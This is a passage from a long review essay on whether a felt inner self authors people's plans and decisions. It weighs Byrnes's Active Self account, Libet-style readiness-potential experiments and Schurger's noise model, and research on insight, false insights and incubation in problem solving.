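The same combination occurs in a person's own mind. An attractive thought, such as a week by the sea, sets off planning. The person can't predict that they will think of the ferry, but can predict that the planning will probably end in a holiday. People explain this pattern in animals and in each other by supposing that an agent wants something, and on this account they explain it in their own minds the same way.

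Byrnes supports these steps with everyday examples, but they remain a hypothesis. One reader doubted that surprise could explain why animals seem alive, and suggested that people start from a template of a mind that already includes goals, emotions, memories and beliefs. Byrnes replied that people see a cockroach as alive and as wanting to reach a hiding place without thinking it has emotions or memory.

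### Whether anything in the brain answers to the Active Self

Byrnes holds that nothing corresponds to the Active Self as people conceive of it. They think of it as inherently unpredictable, with nothing behind it that determines what it wants. But he thinks that whether something seems unpredictable in this way depends on the observer. Homer seems alive in a repeat of *The Simpsons* although everything he does is entirely predictable, while the clicks of a Geiger counter are truly random and seem mechanical. What people want also has causes. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last post in the series, gives the example of hunger. An empty stomach releases a hormone that acts on cells deep in the brain, and these make the idea of food attractive.

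This is a good argument against an agent without causes, but the authorship claim doesn't require such an agent. Something causes a thermostat to switch, but the thermostat still turns on the heating. A brain could contain a controller that selects goals because of hormones, habits and upbringing, and people could be wrong only about how independent it is. To cast doubt on that kind of controller, Byrnes needs to explain planning without it.

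### The pillow and the cigarette

One of Byrnes's examples is a person who wants to get out of bed but can't bear to leave a soft pillow. According to Byrnes, this person is drawn at some moments to the thought of themselves getting up and catching the train, and at others to the feeling of the pillow. Either thought can start them planning. The thought of the train leads them to make a deal (if they reach the station early enough, they can have a mocha) and to get up one small movement at a time. The thought of the pillow leads them to look for reasons why five more minutes would be fine.

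The person feels as though they want to get up and the pillow is stopping them. According to Byrnes, this is because a thought about oneself getting up seems to come from the Active Self, while a thought about softness seems to be only about the pillow. The desire to stay in bed therefore feels like an urge from outside, even though it can also set off planning.

A person can even start planning for a goal they have rejected. Suppose someone who is trying to quit smoking remembers a cigarette at the bottom of their father's bag. They take everything out, get the cigarette and put everything back. This takes planning, but the person may say afterwards that they did it without thinking. Byrnes suggests that they did think, but never thought of themselves as smoking.

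A more elaborate plan would be to drive to Jo's house, where the smell of smoke and the supply of cigarettes would overcome the person's commitment to quit. To make this plan, they have to think about their commitment and how they are likely to feel later. That makes them think of themselves smoking again, which they dislike, so the plan loses its appeal and they may stop planning.

Because the most powerful plans often involve managing one's own mind, Byrnes expects sophisticated planning to serve mostly endorsed goals, meaning goals that still appeal to people when they picture themselves pursuing them. This would make it look as if the Active Self did all the serious planning. He explains willpower similarly, as holding the thought of getting up so firmly in mind that it keeps out the thought of the pillow. Someone who wants to stay in bed can't do the same, because picturing themselves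 there puts them off. He thinks willpower often fails because controlling attention is itself unpleasant, but he doesn't think anyone has yet measured the brain signal this explanation would require.

The link between endorsement and sophisticated planning is hard to test. Some people plan elaborately to hide a habit they say they hate. A defender of the theory could reply that they endorse the habit while planning, but if the planning is the only evidence of endorsement, the theory becomes true by definition. A fairer test would be to ask people in advance which goals they endorse, then compare how far ahead they plan for each goal and how much the plans depend on managing their own moods.

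### Planning without a felt planner

Byrnes's account preserves much of the argument for general-purpose search. In it, planning begins for whatever thought is attractive, whether that is catching the train, staying in bed or getting a cigarette. This is close to a retargetable search in which attraction supplies the goal. A driver could wrongly believe that a tiny navigator sits behind the dashboard and still get to Seattle. Similarly, people could be wrong about what starts their planning and still plan effectively for very different goals.

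His examples do not show that one process does all this planning. In his framework, learned heuristics bring new thoughts to mind and make them attractive or unattractive, and those heuristics could be as specialised as a chess grandmaster's. The framework also counts somewhat against the neutrality claim, because it implies that people have fewer strategies available when they plan for a goal they reject.

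The most direct evidence that people can plan without the felt reasoner comes from people who lose it. Byrnes discusses research on people who, after extensive meditation, reported no sense of agency and no ability to make decisions. They felt that life was unfolding while they watched, yet many were still energetically writing books or pursuing tenure.

The meditators' reports have the usual weaknesses of reports about experience, and the meditators could have kept a controller that they no longer noticed. But if the reports are even roughly right, people do not need to feel like a controller to carry out long projects. In *Practically-A-Book Review*, his account of the series, Scott Alexander compares such a change to a switch in how someone sees an animated silhouette of a spinning dancer. Viewers can see her turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and sometimes switch suddenly, though the screen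 shows only changing pixels. Similarly, a series of thoughts about whether to order a taco could seem like a decision by a self or like events that simply happen.

### Selves that do no planning

The philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks that denying all selves goes too far. *Being Someone* (Zahavi, 2005) defends a minimal self and denies that it is a private inner region cut off from the world. In later work, he identifies this self with the first-personal character that all of a person's experiences share. The smell of coffee and the worry about school dates have little in common, but the person experiences each as their own. Hume would not have found this self by looking for one more perception, because it is a feature of how every perception appears.

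Even if Zahavi is right, his view gives little support to the authorship claim, because a first-personal character doesn't select goals or start trains of thought. It also gives little support to the unity claim, because thoughts about the holiday and the spreadsheet could both appear as one's own even if separate mechanisms produced them.

Galen Strawson, another philosopher, thinks selves exist but are very brief. As Zahavi describes the view, each distinct experience has its own experiencer, so a human being has a vast number of selves over a lifetime. Zahavi objects that many changing experiences can share one first-personal character. Their disagreement doesn't settle how many reasoners the mind contains, since a single planning mechanism could serve many of Strawson's successive selves.

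Strawson also denies that everyone experiences life as a story, and says that he himself doesn't. *The Self As A Universal Necessity* considers his objections alongside Dennett's picture of the self as the author of an autobiography. His objections matter because, as Rea notes in *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*, writers have credited narrative with unifying consciousness and explaining important aspects of agency. If people with no sense of a life story can plan years ahead, that kind of planning doesn't depend on a sense of a life story. Dennett could reply that a self may be a useful abstraction for observers even if the person they observe never tells the story.

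### Readers who find nobody there

Some readers of *The Active Self* did not recognise the concept in themselves. One, who had a mostly unified sense of self, was astonished that an earlier version described goals as being inside an inner agent, and had assumed this was a metaphor. Another looked for the agent in the moment between ranking the options and acting on the best one, and in most everyday situations found nothing there. Byrnes answered that anyone with a notion of willpower must also have a notion of something that exercises it. The second reader replied that willpower didn't clearly correspond to anything either, and said that when they finished a piece of work despite being tired, the thought that someone depended on them had simply raised the work's ranking.

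The second reader also described a process that had narrated all their decisions until 2013, trying explanations until one fitted. When the narration stopped, the ranking and acting continued as before.

A few comments on a blog post can't show how common such minds are, and these readers may have the concept without noticing it. Byrnes already limits his account to what he calls the conventional self-model. But the comments count against the claim that all people find a single inner reasoner when they introspect. Someone who finds the unity claim obvious from experience may again be generalising from one kind of mind, as people do with inner speech.

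### Steering by a map

A model can also control the thing it represents. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael, 2006) argues this using the example of a ship that steers by a map. The crew take readings, and a computer uses them to work out the ship's position and mark it on the map. The computer then compares this position with the destination, selects a course and sends orders to the crew, and the cycle repeats. The crew could be automatons with no idea where they are. The map is a model of the ship and its surroundings, and the ship's movements depend on it.

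Ismael contrasts the ship with a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the whole. Dennett has used termites to show that behaviour can look purposeful without central supervision. Ismael accepts this, but argues that he sometimes treats the conscious self-model like a map that is carefully drawn aboard the ship and then ignored, though she acknowledges that elsewhere he gives it a central role. She thinks evolution would be unlikely to produce a model that takes so many resources unless it did something. This argument is suggestive at best, since a trait that takes many resources can be a by-product of something else. Whether the conscious model comes early enough to guide an action is a matter for experiments, and the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that they willed an act instead of observing themselves will it.

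Metzinger also gives the self-model an important causal role. He cites a proof by Conant and Ashby that whatever regulates a complex system must become a model of it, so a brain probably models the body it controls. But the model could still be wrong about how thoughts begin, just as a ship's crew can navigate by an accurate map of the rocks while being mistaken about how the computer drew it.

In Byrnes's examples, too, the self-model affects what people do, since picturing oneself smoking ends the trip to Jo's house. His view and Ismael's are therefore closer than they look, because a person's idea of themselves can influence their plans even if it includes an agent that doesn't exist.

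Ismael also defends a weaker kind of unity than the unity claim requires. She compares the "I" of conscious thought to the "we" of a Supreme Court ruling. The justices disagree, argue and then issue one opinion, which belongs to the court and guides what other people do. A mind that reached one opinion in this way could still contain many separate reasoners.

Even if a self-model controls behaviour, that doesn't mean it set the goals. Ismael likens the conscious stream to a chief executive who sets long-term goals, but in her ship example, the destination is already set when the computer starts comparing routes. A self-model could likewise guide someone to the ferry terminal without having chosen the holiday.

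## Checking whether the feeling of deciding shows what decided

Someone who presses "Book" on a ferry company's website usually feels that they caused the booking. The authorship claim relies heavily on this feeling, which is presumably how people notice the felt reasoner selecting goals and starting the reasoning. Experimenters can test how reliable the feeling is by looking for cases where people cause an act without feeling that they did, or feel that they caused an act when they didn't.

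### How an act comes to feel willed

Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* that people infer that they willed an act, much as they infer that one billiard ball made another move. They make this inference when a thought about the act comes shortly before it, matches it, and seems to be its only cause.

Suppose someone looks at a tree on a windless day, and a branch moves just after they think it will. If this happened again, they would start to feel that they were moving it. They wouldn't feel this if the thought came after the movement, if something else moved instead, or if they noticed a lumberjack shaking the trunk. Wegner and Wheatley think people's feeling of moving their own arms and legs arises in the same way.

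On this theory, one unconscious process could produce the thought "I'll book the ferry" while another produced the press of the button. The thought may also help cause the press, but the feeling of will is not an observation of that link. Wegner and Wheatley go further and conclude that the real causes of behaviour are never present in consciousness. An account of how the feeling arises can't establish that much stronger claim.

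### A cursor that someone else stopped

Wegner and Wheatley tested whether timing matters. Each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate, who worked for the experimenters but posed as another student. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects, stopping about every 30 seconds. The student also heard words such as "swan" through headphones and believed the confederate was hearing different ones.

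On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to stop on a particular object. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. After each stop, the student rated it from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52, close to the 56 they gave when the confederate let them stop the cursor themselves. Ratings were higher when the name came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards. Students probably weren't helping to make the forced stops, because when they were free to stop anywhere, they didn't stop significantly closer to objects they had just heard named.

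The experiment is often cited, but its data are limited. The confederate couldn't always force a stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each interval, and just eight students had ratings at all four. The scale also gave students no way to say that their partner had made the stop. Because the task was joint, a rating near 50 could mean that they felt they had contributed to a shared decision rather than stopped the cursor alone. Even so, the effect of timing suggests that hearing "swan" at the right moment increased their sense of having contributed.

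Later experiments applied the idea to other tasks instead of repeating this one. For example, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found in *Everyday Magical Powers* that people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think ill of the victim. Such results make the theory more plausible, but they don't show that the cursor result would hold up in a larger sample.

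Inference is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, notes that inference doesn't easily explain changes in the sense of agency that depend on how well the brain predicts the results of a movement. For instance, sensations that people produce themselves can seem weaker than the same sensations from outside, and inferences made afterwards can't easily account for that.

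### Acts that feel like someone else's

Facilitated communication was meant to help people with communication disorders type. A helper steadied the person's hand at a keyboard, and many helpers were convinced that the person was choosing the words. According to Wegner and Wheatley, research showed that the content came entirely from the helpers.

Wegner and Fuller produced a similar effect in college students. A confederate rested their fingers on top of each student's, and the researchers asked the student to sense the confederate's tiny muscle movements and press "yes" or "no" on the confederate's behalf. The student heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States, and thought the confederate heard them too, but the confederate heard nothing. Students still answered 87% of the questions correctly, and they gave the confederate 37% of the credit for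 the answers.

Alien hand syndrome is a neurological condition in which a hand seems to act by itself. One patient's left hand grabbed nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she tied the arm down at night. She accepted that the hand was hers but spoke of it as if it were independent. Wegner and Wheatley use the case to show that people can perform apparently voluntary acts without a feeling of will. But the case is weak evidence that the feeling misleads people. The hand often acted against her intentions, and if they weren't causing its movements, she was right not to feel that they were.

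Brain stimulation can produce either the feeling or the movement without the other. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes surgical patients who felt an urge to move a body part, but did not move it, when doctors stimulated areas involved in preparing movements. Stimulating the primary motor area, which is closer to the final command to the muscles, could make patients move and feel that something outside them had imposed the movement. In a study that Wegner and Wheatley describe, magnetic stimulation influenced which index finger people moved, but they still felt they were choosing freely.

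These cases show that the feeling of will can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong in daily life. Similarly, a petrol gauge that misreads near a magnet may be accurate on every ordinary journey. Wegner and Wheatley expect the feeling to match the real causes some of the time.

### Libet's clock

The feeling of deciding could also come too late to start an act. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested this by asking students to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. The researchers averaged the recordings from each series of 40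 movements to reveal this potential.

Libet (1985), in *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action*, gives roughly this timeline for movements that people had not planned in advance:

| Time before movement | Event |
|---|---|
| 550 milliseconds | The readiness potential begins |
| 200 milliseconds | The person first notices wanting to move |
| 0 | The muscle becomes active |

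In series that included some planned movements, the signal began even earlier, about 800 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous act before the person is aware of deciding to do it. If so, the felt reasoner doesn't start the act, because the person becomes aware of deciding roughly a third of a second after the brain has begun it.

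The reported times depend on memory and on matching an urge to a moving spot. To estimate the error, the researchers also had students time a faint pulse on the skin, and the students were fairly accurate. But the researchers knew when each pulse occurred, and they had no such independent time to compare with the reported time of an urge. In three of the series, students also said that a few of their movements had surprised them because they hadn't noticed any urge beforehand.

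In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Am I free?*, Libet's team limits its conclusion to fairly spontaneous acts, performed without conscious deliberation or planning. The team also suggests that people could consciously veto an act in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it happens. That would give the felt reasoner some control over action, but the authorship claim requires it to start acts, not just stop them.

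### Averaging noise backwards

Libet's argument depends on treating the start of the readiness potential as a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, propose that the early part of the signal is mostly noise. In their model, when a person is told to move at some point soon, the instruction brings activity in the motor system closer to a threshold. The activity then drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it crosses the threshold.

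This drift can look like a steady build-up because of how researchers calculate the readiness potential. They line up the recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards, so they include only stretches of drift that ended in a crossing. A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a level goes up or down by 1 every half-second, depending on the toss of a coin, and the person moves as soon as it reaches 5. Four runs might end like this:

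| Run | 2.5 s before | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The average stays level and then climbs more and more steeply, like the readiness potential with its sign reversed (the real signal is negative). But only run D climbed the whole way. In run A, the level reached 4 twice and fell back, and nothing distinguished those rises from the one that ended in a movement. The last coin toss decided the outcome each time, though someone who saw only the average might think that a decision had been under way for more than a second.

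The actual model adds a constant upward push and a leak that drains the level faster the higher it gets. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) lists the original settings as a push of 0.11, a leak of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the level would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22. That is below the threshold, so the push alone would never produce a movement, but it keeps the level close enough for a random rise to take it over the threshold.

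Schurger and colleagues chose their model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings then closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. In their model, activity crosses the threshold about 150 milliseconds before the button press, which is also when their participants, on average, reported the urge to move. If they are right, Libet dated the decision too early, and the feeling of deciding isn't late.

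The researchers also tested the model by interrupting people at random with a click, the signal to press the button at once. If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold at the click. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that began well before the click, although nobody could have predicted when it would come. The researchers excluded the rare trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

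Schurger and colleagues say their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect random activity. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues found that brain signals became less variable from trial to trial before self-initiated acts, which suggests that a consistent process prepares them. This doesn't refute the noise model, because runs that end at the same threshold also become more alike as they approach it, as the last columns of the table show. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out, the early signal would have some predictive value under either explanation. In the example, a level of 4 makes a movement more likely than a level of 0 does, but it doesn't mean the brain has decided to move.

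### Choices that matter

Few people care exactly when they flex a wrist, so *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. On each trial, the 18 participants saw the names of two charities. In some blocks they chose which charity they wanted to receive $1,000. In others they pressed left or right, knowing that each charity would get $500 either way.

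People took the meaningful choices seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on them, compared with 1.0 second on the arbitrary ones, and 91% of their meaningful choices matched the ratings they had given the charities beforehand. About half of the arbitrary choices (52%) did, which is close to chance.

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found none before the meaningful ones. The evidence for its absence is mixed. Their original analysis of the signal's size was inconclusive, while a second, which measured the signal against a period just before the movement, gave moderate support for its absence. An analysis of the signal's slope, which doesn't depend on the comparison period, gave stronger support. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed a significant slope before arbitrary choices and 5 did before meaningful ones.

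This makes it risky to apply Libet's conclusion to decisions that people care about. But it doesn't show that conscious deliberation made those decisions. A process that produces no readiness potential could still be unconscious, and the participants' values could have guided their hand movements through a process they couldn't observe.

### Asking people whether they were preparing

If the early signal were a decision that people could detect, they should be more likely to say they were preparing to move when the signal was present. Some earlier studies found this, but Gavenas and colleagues suspected that these studies had included trials on which the movement was already too far along to stop.

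The researchers told participants to press a key whenever they felt like it once about 3 seconds had passed, but to hold back if they heard a tone. After the tone, participants said whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded. The researchers separated out the trials on which participants failed to stop.

In the remaining trials, brain activity just before the tone was similar whether people answered yes or no. When the researchers put the failures back in with the "yes" answers, a difference appeared, as they had expected. The main analysis included only 20 people, but it gave strong evidence that the two kinds of trial were equivalent.

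Participants' answers weren't random, since they were more likely to say yes the longer they had waited. The researchers simulated several models to find out what the answers could be based on. The model that fit best combined drifting noise with answers that depended on whether activity kept rising in the fraction of a second after the tone. In that model, people asked about their state at the tone base their answers on what happened just after it. Other models of how movements begin have not been ruled out, but if this one is right, even a prompt and simple report about preparing to act is partly a reconstruction.

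### Intentions that work

Philosophers have objected that a mistaken feeling in some cases doesn't show that intentions never cause acts. Nahmias (2005) questions whether the experience of authorship would be an illusion even if Wegner's theory were accurate. An inferred feeling of authorship could still be correct, just as people are usually right when they infer from steam that a kettle is hot. In *Effective Intentions* (2009), Alfred Mele argues that the brain activity Libet recorded could be an urge or an early step towards an intention rather than a decision.

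Mele also points to experiments on specific plans. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies plans of the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". For example, a person who wants to exercise more might decide, "If it's Monday and I've finished work, then I'll go straight to the pool." In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found that the plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of about 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect.

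Experiments that randomly assign some people to make a plan provide good evidence that planning changes behaviour. This counts against the idea that intentions merely accompany acts that have other causes. But making a plan involves both conscious thought and brain processes that people don't notice, and comparing planners with non-planners can't show which of these changed the behaviour.

These plans also show how a person's plan can cause an act without the person feeling that they decided on it. Wegner and Wheatley cite Gollwitzer's proposal that once the trigger occurs, the planned act may follow automatically, with no conscious thought just beforehand. On their theory, the swimmer could then arrive at the pool with little feeling of having decided to go, even though they planned it the week before. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that a thought has to come within a few seconds of an act,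 or perhaps up to 30 seconds, to make the act feel willed. The feeling is therefore a poor guide to the effects of long-term plans, where the authorship claim matters most.

### Choosing a moment and choosing a goal

Libet's students had already chosen to take part and agreed to move at some point, and nobody recorded their brain activity while they made those choices. The experiment therefore concerns when they carried out a goal they already had. In Schurger's model, too, noise determines only when a person makes a movement they have already agreed to make.

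Schurger and colleagues describe someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. Random activity may explain why the person reaches for it now and not half a second later, but not why they wanted coffee. Similarly, explaining why someone pressed "Book" at a particular second would not explain how they came to want a holiday.

Very little of this evidence bears directly on how people choose goals. The donation study comes closest, but the researchers supplied the charities and the task, and participants, who had already rated the charities, were applying values they brought with them. In most of the experiments on specific plans, participants already have the goal or the researcher gives it to them.

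A direct test would need to study a goal as it forms. Researchers could give people a new goal without their noticing, then ask whether they had chosen it themselves. The surveys with secretly reversed answers did something similar for opinions, and many people defended the reversed view as their own. But defending an opinion for a few minutes is much easier than pursuing a goal for a year. The other half of the authorship claim, that the felt reasoner starts the reasoning, would need a different test, because Libet and Schurger timed the start of a movement, not of a train of thought.

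## Checking for problem solving that nobody feels

People may also reason without noticing it. Someone gives up on a faulty spreadsheet, goes to make tea and suddenly knows which formula is wrong. If a hidden process found the fault, the person could introspect on the answer but not on the reasoning behind it. But there may have been no hidden reasoning, and the break may have helped only because the person stopped staring at the wrong column. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need evidence of progress that doesn't depend on the solver feeling it.

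### Two cords and a pendulum

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier described an experiment in which he asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the room also contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. The least obvious solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

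About four in ten people thought of this without help. When others had been stuck for several minutes, Maier set one of the cords swinging, as if by accident. Almost as many people then found the solution, typically within 45 seconds, according to Nisbett and Wilson.

Maier immediately asked them how they got the idea. Most said something like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor reported images of monkeys swinging through trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also tried another hint, twirling a weight on a cord. It helped nobody, but people who had seen both hints credited the twirling.

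A few of these people may have been about to solve the problem anyway, but the short delay makes that unlikely for most of them. The result is good evidence that people can fail to notice where an idea came from. It is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning, because the sight of a swinging cord could bring swinging to mind directly, much as memorising "ocean" and "moon" made people more likely to name Tide. Later versions of the experiment fit this simpler explanation. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* describes one in which people solved the problem more often after moving their arms in a way related to the solution. *The Role of Motor Activity in Insight Problem Solving* describes another, with two possible solutions, in which people's own movements influenced which one they found.

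### Getting warmer

Someone who solves a problem by means-ends analysis should feel the answer getting closer with each step. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested this by having people mark a line between "cold" and "hot" every 15 seconds while they worked. The routine problems in their first experiment included a version of the Tower of Hanoi, and those in their second were school algebra. The insight problems were puzzles that people supposedly solve all at once. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. (The answer is day 59.)

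Warmth climbed during the last minute before a correct answer on algebra problems, but on insight problems it hardly rose until the answer came. This was only a tendency, with many exceptions for both kinds of problem.

People were also poor at predicting which insight problems they would solve. Their rankings of the algebra problems correlated 0.40 with their later success, but their rankings of the insight problems correlated only 0.08, which is close to chance. The whole group's success rates predicted an individual's results on the insight problems far better, with a correlation of 0.77. Morris and colleagues found that people could explain their own choices better than observers could, but here an observer who knew only how hard each puzzle was would have predicted the solver's success better than the solver did.

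Flat warmth ratings alone can't show whether people make progress without feeling it or make no progress until something suddenly changes. Eye movements can help distinguish the two. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* compares two sets of recordings from people solving matchstick puzzles. In one, solvers began looking at the important parts of the puzzle long before they found the solution, which suggests gradual progress. In the other, they began only just before they found it, so both patterns seem to occur.

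Warmth ratings are not a dependable sign of insight either. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), which Metcalfe co-wrote, 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done, and their ratings showed no difference between solutions that came by insight and those that did not. Metcalfe and Wiebe had sorted their problems into insight and noninsight problems partly by reputation, but *Insight Is Not in the Problem* reports that people can solve either kind with a feeling of insight or by working through the steps.

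### Pine, crab, sauce

In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (2004), Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues avoided the sorting problem by using one kind of puzzle and asking people after each solution whether it had come with an "Aha!". Each puzzle gave three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and people had to find a word that goes with all of them ("apple"). They reported insight for a little over half of their solutions.

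Brain scans of 13 people showed more activity near the front of the right temporal lobe when a solution came with insight. Scalp recordings from 19 others showed a burst of fast electrical activity over the same area, starting about 0.3 seconds before they pressed a button to say they had the answer. Pressing a button takes about that long, so Jung-Beeman and colleagues think the burst marks the moment the answer becomes conscious. The burst therefore helps show when the answer arrived, but it does not record the work that produced it.

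A burst of slower activity at the back of the head came earlier, between about 1.4 and 0.4 seconds before the button press. The researchers suggest that the brain was reducing visual input so that a weak idea could strengthen. They had not predicted this burst, and their explanation needs a separate test. It is also unclear whether the temporal area causes insight. A 2017 experiment, *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, found that stimulating this area had no significant effect on verbal insight.

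The better evidence of hidden progress comes from reading times. Jung-Beeman and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had not yet solved a puzzle read its solution aloud faster than an unrelated word, so something had made the solution more available before they could report it.

But the mind may have reached "apple" without proposing candidates and testing them. "Pine", "crab" and "sauce" are each associated with "apple", and if those associations add up, "apple" will come out ahead of words linked to only one of the three.

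### How far to trust an "Aha!"

Answers that come with insight are correct more often than answers people reach by analysis. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* mentions this result for word puzzles, anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks. It also gives a likely explanation, that an insight comes to mind complete or not at all, whereas someone working step by step may run short of time and guess.

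The feeling is weaker evidence of how the person reached the answer. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins. The students described the first move they thought of, tried to solve the puzzle, and then rated how much the solution had felt like an "Aha!" moment. Correct solutions got higher ratings than wrong ones, but the feeling was strongest when the first move was already right. If it came from escaping a mistaken approach, it should have been strongest when the first move was wrong and the final answer right.

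Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an "Aha!" from cues such as pleasure or the ease of finding an answer. This resembles Wegner's theory of how people come to feel that they willed an act. Wiley and Miller allow that some students may have changed their approach before reporting a first move.

Researchers can also produce a feeling of insight with a wrong answer. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, found such cases among people working out magic tricks, and Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, set out to cause them. In their study, 150 students read lists of related words to memorise, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved anagrams. One anagram in each set looked like a word that fitted the list but had a different solution, as when the letters of "endanger" are arranged to look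 like "gardener". Students had a false insight on 37% of these trials, compared with 7 to 9% on the others. The false insights felt only slightly weaker than the true ones, with average ratings of 5.8 and 6.1 out of 10.

Strong false insights may also be harder to give up. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, people compared their answers with the correct ones. When they insisted that a wrong answer was right, they had usually given it a higher "Aha!" rating.

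### What a break does

Psychologists call setting a problem aside "incubation". Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that it helped by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. It helped most, by about 0.65, on tasks with many possible answers, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, and less on verbal and visual insight puzzles. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand, and when they spent the break on an easy task instead of a demanding one or nothing.

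A break could help people solve a problem because they forget a wrong approach, rest, secretly keep thinking about the problem, or continue working on it unconsciously. These explanations lead to different predictions about when a break should help and what people should do during it.

| Explanation | Does a break help before people have started work? | Which filler task helps more? | Does the filler task suffer? |
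|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a wrong approach | No | One similar to the problem, because it interferes with the memory | No |
| Rest | No | One unlike the problem | No |
| Secret conscious thinking | Yes | No clear prediction | Yes |
| Unconscious work | Yes | One unlike the problem, because it leaves the necessary resources free | Not necessarily |

The most informative design therefore gives people the problem and then distracts them before they can begin. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, reviews experiments of this kind, several from his own laboratory. People who were asked for unusual uses of an object did best with an immediate break, less well with a break in the middle of the task, and worst with no break. They did the filler tasks as well as people who had nothing else to think about. Breaks also helped more when the filler task differed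 in kind from the problem, such as a spatial task during a verbal problem or a verbal task during a spatial one. Gilhooly concludes that unconscious work best explains the benefit of an immediate break.

Forgetting still seems to help people who have started with a wrong idea. In an experiment that Gilhooly describes, people who were given misleading clues to a word problem were more likely to solve it if they forgot the clues during a break. In another, people stuck on a geometry puzzle benefited as much from a 4-minute break as from a 12-minute one, which suggests that turning away from the puzzle was enough.

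The case for unconscious work is reasonable but narrow. Much of it comes from one laboratory and from tasks in which people list ideas. Some participants may have thought of an idea or two while reading the instructions, and a few stray thoughts about the problem during the break might not noticeably harm their performance on a filler task. In an experiment that sampled people's thoughts, those who thought about the problem more often during the break did no better afterwards, which makes this less of a worry.

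### Whether there is a night shift

Even if unconscious work occurs, it may not resemble conscious search. Gilhooly borrows an illustration of unconscious work that does resemble it. A man spends his working day systematically rearranging the letters of a very long anagram. At five o'clock a colleague takes over, and at seven he phones the man with the answer. The answer seems to the man to come from nowhere, although his colleague found it by continuing the same systematic search.

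Gilhooly doubts that the unconscious works like this. To multiply 364 by 279, a person has to keep the goal and several intermediate results in mind, and he thinks holding them so actively makes them conscious. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who believed strongly in unconscious work, wrote that it never delivers the finished result of a long calculation. The psychologist Ran Hassin argues instead that unconscious processes can do all the fundamental things conscious ones can, and cites experiments in which sums that people were not aware of seeing appeared to influence their later responses. Gilhooly answers that making related numbers more available is far from carrying out a many-step calculation.

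If he is right, unconscious work can supply ideas to try but can't follow a long chain of subgoals. This fits the chess protocols, where promising moves came to mind and players could then describe the lines they examined. Benito might likewise think of the hostel without knowing why, but still have to work out consciously where to put the five people who won't fit.

### Distraction and difficult choices

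The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went much further. He argued that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, so people should make complex choices better after a distraction than after careful deliberation. In a typical experiment, people read 48 facts about four cars. Half then thought about the cars for three minutes while the others did a word puzzle, and everyone chose a car. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% chose the best option after distraction, compared with 31% after deliberation.

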